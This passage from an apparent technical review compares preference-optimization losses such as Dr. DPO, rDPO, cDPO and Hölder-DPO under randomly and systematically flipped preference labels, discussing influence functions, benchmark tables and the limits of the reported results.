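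The influence function is defined at the clean data, so the denominator should be the average of p^(1/β′) over the clean pairs, and this average stays above zero as an added mislabel becomes extreme. Under the other assumptions used by Fujisawa and colleagues, the mislabel's influence is proportional to p^(1/β′)(1 − p) and falls to zero for every finite β′, so the full-data Dr. DPO loss is redescending by their definition.

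The two methods are closely related. The first term of the γ-score, one of the robust objectives that Fujisawa and colleagues discuss, is the Dr. DPO loss with γ = 1/β′. The Hölder-DPO loss in their code gives each pair a gradient factor proportional to p^γ(1 − p)², which behaves like Dr. DPO's when p is small and shrinks faster when p is near 1. The code averages over pairs without a logarithm, so a pair's discount doesn't depend on the rest of the batch and applies even in a batch of one.

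Both losses discount less extreme mislabels only modestly. At β′ = 1, a flipped pair with p = 0.3 has a factor of 0.21 under Dr. DPO, close to the maximum of 0.25. Close comparisons produce many such pairs, and their influence remains substantial even though the loss is redescending.

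## Results under label noise

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO against plain DPO and three rivals. Conservative DPO (cDPO) smooths the labels: it treats each one as correct with probability 1 − c, where c is a flip rate that the developer assumes in advance. Its loss for a pair is

−(1 − c) log p − c log(1 − p).

Robust DPO (rDPO) also assumes a flip rate, but reverses the sign of the second term and rescales:

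( −(1 − c) log p + c log(1 − p) ) / (1 − 2c).

If labels flip at random at exactly the rate c, the rDPO loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean labels. cDPO and rDPO therefore move the learned probability in opposite directions from plain DPO's. In the earlier example, a 20% flip rate lowers plain DPO's learned probability from 0.90 to 0.74. With c = 0.2, cDPO lowers it further to 0.64, while rDPO restores it to 0.90.

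Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, (m/β − 1/(2β))², which pulls every margin toward 0.5. This stops the model from raising a margin without limit to fit a single label. However, a wrong label has more influence on training the more it contradicts the model's preference.

### The main test on Anthropic HH

The main test used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on Anthropic HH for one epoch (one pass through the data), then ran one epoch of preference training with β = 0.1. They swapped the labels of randomly chosen training pairs at flip rates from 0 to 40%. To measure the win rate, GPT-4 again compared the model's responses with the dataset's chosen responses.

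| | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, no flips (%) | 63.63 | 64.37 | 66.22 |
| 10% flips | 62.27 | 62.72 | 65.38 |
| 20% flips | 61.28 | 62.53 | 64.19 |
| 30% flips | 58.54 | 60.56 | 62.65 |
| 40% flips | 55.23 | 57.11 | 58.83 |
| Win rate, no flips (%) | 54.36 | 52.15 | 56.67 |
| Win rate, 40% flips | 49.00 | 53.54 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate method at every flip rate. Its lead over DPO was already 2.59 percentage points without flips and grew to 3.60 points at a flip rate of 40%. Between those two settings, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell by 7.39 points, only slightly less than DPO's (8.40) and about as much as rDPO's (7.26).

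cDPO scored almost the same as DPO, with an accuracy of 63.48% without flips and 55.31% at a flip rate of 40%. This is what one would expect from a method that shrinks the margins without changing which response comes out ahead. Its win rates were lower than DPO's, at 51.46% and 45.68%. IPO's accuracy was 3.78% higher than DPO's on average in relative terms, compared with about 5.5% for Dr. DPO.

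Wu and colleagues report a 25.81% improvement in win rate at 40% flips. This is also a relative figure. The win rate rose by 12.65 percentage points, from 49.00% to 61.65%.

Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is hard to tell how much the scores would vary with another random seed. The rDPO results may help, because rDPO's loss is identical to DPO's when its assumed flip rate, c, is zero. If Wu and colleagues set c to the true rate, the gaps between the two methods without flips, 0.74 points in accuracy and 2.21 in win rate, come only from variation between runs. If they used a larger c, the gaps can't be used to estimate that variation.

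### Why the win rate rises with noise

The oddest result in the table is that Dr. DPO's win rate was 4.98 points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none, although its accuracy was 7.39 points lower. Wu and colleagues cite the rise as evidence that the method adapts well to noise. But discounting wrong labels can at best undo the damage they cause, so it doesn't explain why the win rate rose.

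Preference accuracy measures how well a model ranks two existing responses, whereas the win rate measures how well it writes its own. A model could rank pairs less reliably and still write better responses, for instance because it has stayed closer to the reference model.

Flipped labels may well slow a model's movement away from the reference model. In the IMDB experiments, DPO moved away more slowly with 10% or 30% of the labels flipped than with clean labels. The effect could matter more for Dr. DPO because its default loss has no finite optimal margin, so flips that weaken its training signal might act like stopping the training early. Comparing win rates at equal KL divergence from the reference model would test this explanation.

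Chance could also explain a rise of 5 points. If GPT-4 judged 500 prompts, for example, the difference between two win rates near 60% would have a standard error of about 3 points, not counting any variation between training runs. The rise would then be weak evidence, while the lead of 12.65 points over DPO would be fairly secure.

In a second evaluation, at a temperature of 0.7, Dr. DPO showed a smaller rise, from 53.62% to 56.71%. DPO stayed almost level, going from 48.30% to 48.49%, and IPO rose from 51.20% to 52.39%. At 40% flips, Dr. DPO led DPO by 8.22 points. The lead appears in both evaluations, but its size depends on the settings.

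### Summaries, damaged text and the choice of β′

Wu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with answers judged by GPT-4, to compare the models trained on Anthropic HH. Dr. DPO was the only method that beat DPO both with no labels flipped and with 40% flipped. IPO was slightly better than DPO without flipped labels but worse with them.

Dr. DPO's largest gains came on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. Wu and colleagues do not describe flipping any labels in this experiment. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, Dr. DPO had a win rate of 71.29%, compared with 46.70% for DPO. Its lead was 17.3 points at a temperature of 0 and 6.5 points at a temperature of 1, where both methods did badly. These gains are far larger than the 2.31 points on unflipped Anthropic HH data. If they came only from discounting wrong labels, TL;DR would have to contain many mislabeled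 pairs.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues damaged the text instead of the labels. They masked or replaced 5% to 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in Anthropic HH to imitate ambiguous data.

| Share of tokens | DPO, masked (%) | Dr. DPO, masked (%) | DPO, replaced (%) | Dr. DPO, replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.77 | 59.21 | 57.84 | 58.45 |
| 10% | 56.64 | 58.44 | 54.43 | 55.60 |
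| 15% | 54.39 | 56.10 | 52.40 | 53.37 |

Dr. DPO had the higher preference accuracy in all six comparisons. Wu and colleagues write that its advantage grows with the amount of damage, but the advantage peaks at 10% in both halves of the table and is always smaller than the 2.59 points on intact text. This makes sense if Dr. DPO mainly helps with reversed labels. Masking makes two responses harder to compare without making a correct label wrong, so there is less for the weights to correct.

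The best β′ fell as the flip rate rose, so a sharper discount worked better on noisier data. The default of 1 still worked well across the flip rates. Dr. DPO also outperformed DPO when the researchers varied β. It did so with other divergences too, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, without further tuning of β′.

### Wrong labels already in Anthropic HH

Dr. DPO's lead without added flips might mean that Anthropic HH already contains many wrong labels. Fujisawa and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' paper among the evidence for this, and with their own method they estimate that about 25% of the labels are noisy. They train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, with Hölder-DPO, then calculate the scaling factor for the model's pair probabilities that best fits the data. If wrong labels have almost no influence on the model, this factor should be close to the share of correct labels.

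If 25% of the labels were already flipped, adding 40% random flips in the main test would bring the total to 45%, since some of the new flips would correct old errors. The column without added flips would show results at 25% noise. If the test labels had the same error rate, even a perfect model would score 75%, and Dr. DPO's lead of 2.59 points would correspond to about 5.2 points on correct labels.

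But the estimate is uncertain. In an IMDB experiment with a known flip rate of 40%, Fujisawa and colleagues obtained estimates from 24% to 44%, depending on the coefficient γ, and their default, γ = 2, gave the lowest. Anthropic HH, with an estimated flip rate of 25%, could therefore be much noisier. The estimates were nearly perfect, however, on Golden HH, a version of Anthropic HH in which GPT-4 had rewritten the low-quality responses.

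It is also unclear how many of the suspect pairs have reversed labels. When Fujisawa and colleagues inspected them, they often found that both responses answered a harmful request that a model should refuse, so neither response was clearly better. Removing the suspect pairs still helped every method they tried, and DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. This is good evidence that the pairs harmed training, whether or not their labels were reversed.

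Dr. DPO's lead on unflipped data is compatible with hidden label noise but can't establish it, because Dr. DPO could have gained accuracy even on perfect labels. At β′ = 1, it maximizes the average of the pair probability p, which is a smooth version of preference accuracy, the share of pairs with p above 0.5. Plain DPO concentrates on the pairs it fits worst, some of which it may never get right.

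Dr. DPO's lead does not appear in every study, either. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, and compared each method's responses with those of DPO on seven sets of prompts. In the main comparison, which had no injected flips, Dr. DPO's win rate averaged 49.8% over the 21 combinations of model and prompt set, level with DPO. Its worst result was 37.6%, for Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from Anthropic HH. The PLC-DPO method averaged 59.0%. It uses the margin to judge whether each pair's label is right, reversed or uninformative. It reinforces labels it judges right, trains on the opposite label when it judges them reversed, and discourages a large margin when it judges them uninformative.

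### Later comparisons with added flips

Fujisawa and colleagues tested larger models on OASST1, a multilingual dataset of conversations, after flipping 40% of the training labels. GPT-4 again judged the responses.

| Win rate (%) | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| rDPO | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

Dr. DPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points, much less than its 12.65-point lead on Anthropic HH at the same flip rate. Hölder-DPO's lead over Dr. DPO was about as large as Dr. DPO's lead over DPO, or larger. Hölder-DPO also came first on Golden HH with two smaller models, in experiments repeated with ten random seeds.

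Small batches may have put Dr. DPO at a disadvantage. For Golden HH, Fujisawa and colleagues processed four pairs at a time and accumulated gradients over eight such steps. If their code takes the logarithm in Dr. DPO's loss separately at each step, each pair is weighted against only three others. At a flip rate of 40%, the simple calculation from the previous section then gives a probability of about 0.85 for the true order, compared with more than 0.99 when the average covers all 32 pairs and 0.60 for plain DPO. Small batches would therefore weaken Dr. DPO's protection against flipped labels but not Hölder-DPO's, because Hölder-DPO discounts each pair separately. The OASST1 results could also be affected, depending on the batches used there. A rerun with larger batches would show how much of Hölder-DPO's lead comes from the loss itself.

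Qu and colleagues ran the broadest test at several flip rates. They trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR and Anthropic HH, and used GPT-5.1 to compare each method's responses to 800 prompts with those of a DPO model. The win score in the table is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a method that scores 1 is level with DPO.

| Win score against DPO | TL;DR, 20% flips | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% flips | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
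|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| IPO | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Fixed weight p | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| PACMR-DPO | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

These results are the clearest support for Dr. DPO from outside the original team. It beat DPO in all six settings and rDPO in five. On Anthropic HH with 40% of labels flipped, it won 39.9% of the comparisons, lost 16.3% and tied the rest. With 800 prompts, the standard error of a win score is about 0.025, so the small differences between the best methods in that column mean little.

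Dr. DPO's lead over DPO shrank on both datasets as flipped labels rose from 30% to 40%. But in Wu and colleagues' experiment, its lead in win rate was much larger with 40% of labels flipped than with none. The comparisons used different base models and had the judge compare different things, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the newer results give no reason to expect Dr. DPO's lead to keep growing with the noise.

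The row with the fixed weight p helps isolate what makes Dr. DPO work. In this variant, Qu and colleagues multiplied each pair's DPO loss by its current pair probability. If training treats the weight as a constant, the gradient factor is p(1 − p), as in Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, but without the division by the batch average. The variant's scores nearly match Dr. DPO's on TL;DR and differ by about 0.05 or less on Anthropic HH. In these tests, discounting low-probability pairs seems to have mattered more than the logarithm of a batch average that Wu and colleagues derived from DRO.

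PACMR-DPO, Qu and colleagues' own method, learns the weights instead of fixing them. A small network sets each pair's weight from the implicit rewards of its two responses, and is trained to keep the model's preferences stable when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. With 40% of pairs flipped on TL;DR, the network gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.56 and flipped pairs 0.41. On Anthropic HH, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished the two groups. Dr. DPO's lead also shrank on Anthropic HH, possibly because it relies on similar information from the model.

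### Errors that are not random

All these experiments flipped each pair's label with the same probability. This favors Dr. DPO, since at β′ = 1 such flips don't change which model is best on average. But real errors often follow a pattern. Cho and colleagues point to raters and judge models that favor long answers or confident wording.

Suppose 10% of the training pairs contain a longer but worse response, raters choose it 60% of the time, and all other labels are correct. Only 6% of all labels are then wrong, fewer than in any of the tests with added flips, but wrong labels are the majority among the affected pairs. If nothing else in the data counters this bias, plain DPO learns a probability of 0.40 for the better response. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 would strengthen the bias and push this probability toward 0, because the correct labels now look implausible and lose weight.

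An attacker could create such a pattern by flipping the labels on one topic. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies deliberate flips. It uses Dr. DPO as a baseline and groups it with methods designed for random noise or distribution shift. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels is a severe test of how much noise a method can tolerate, but it doesn't show what happens when a small share of the labels are wrong in the same direction.
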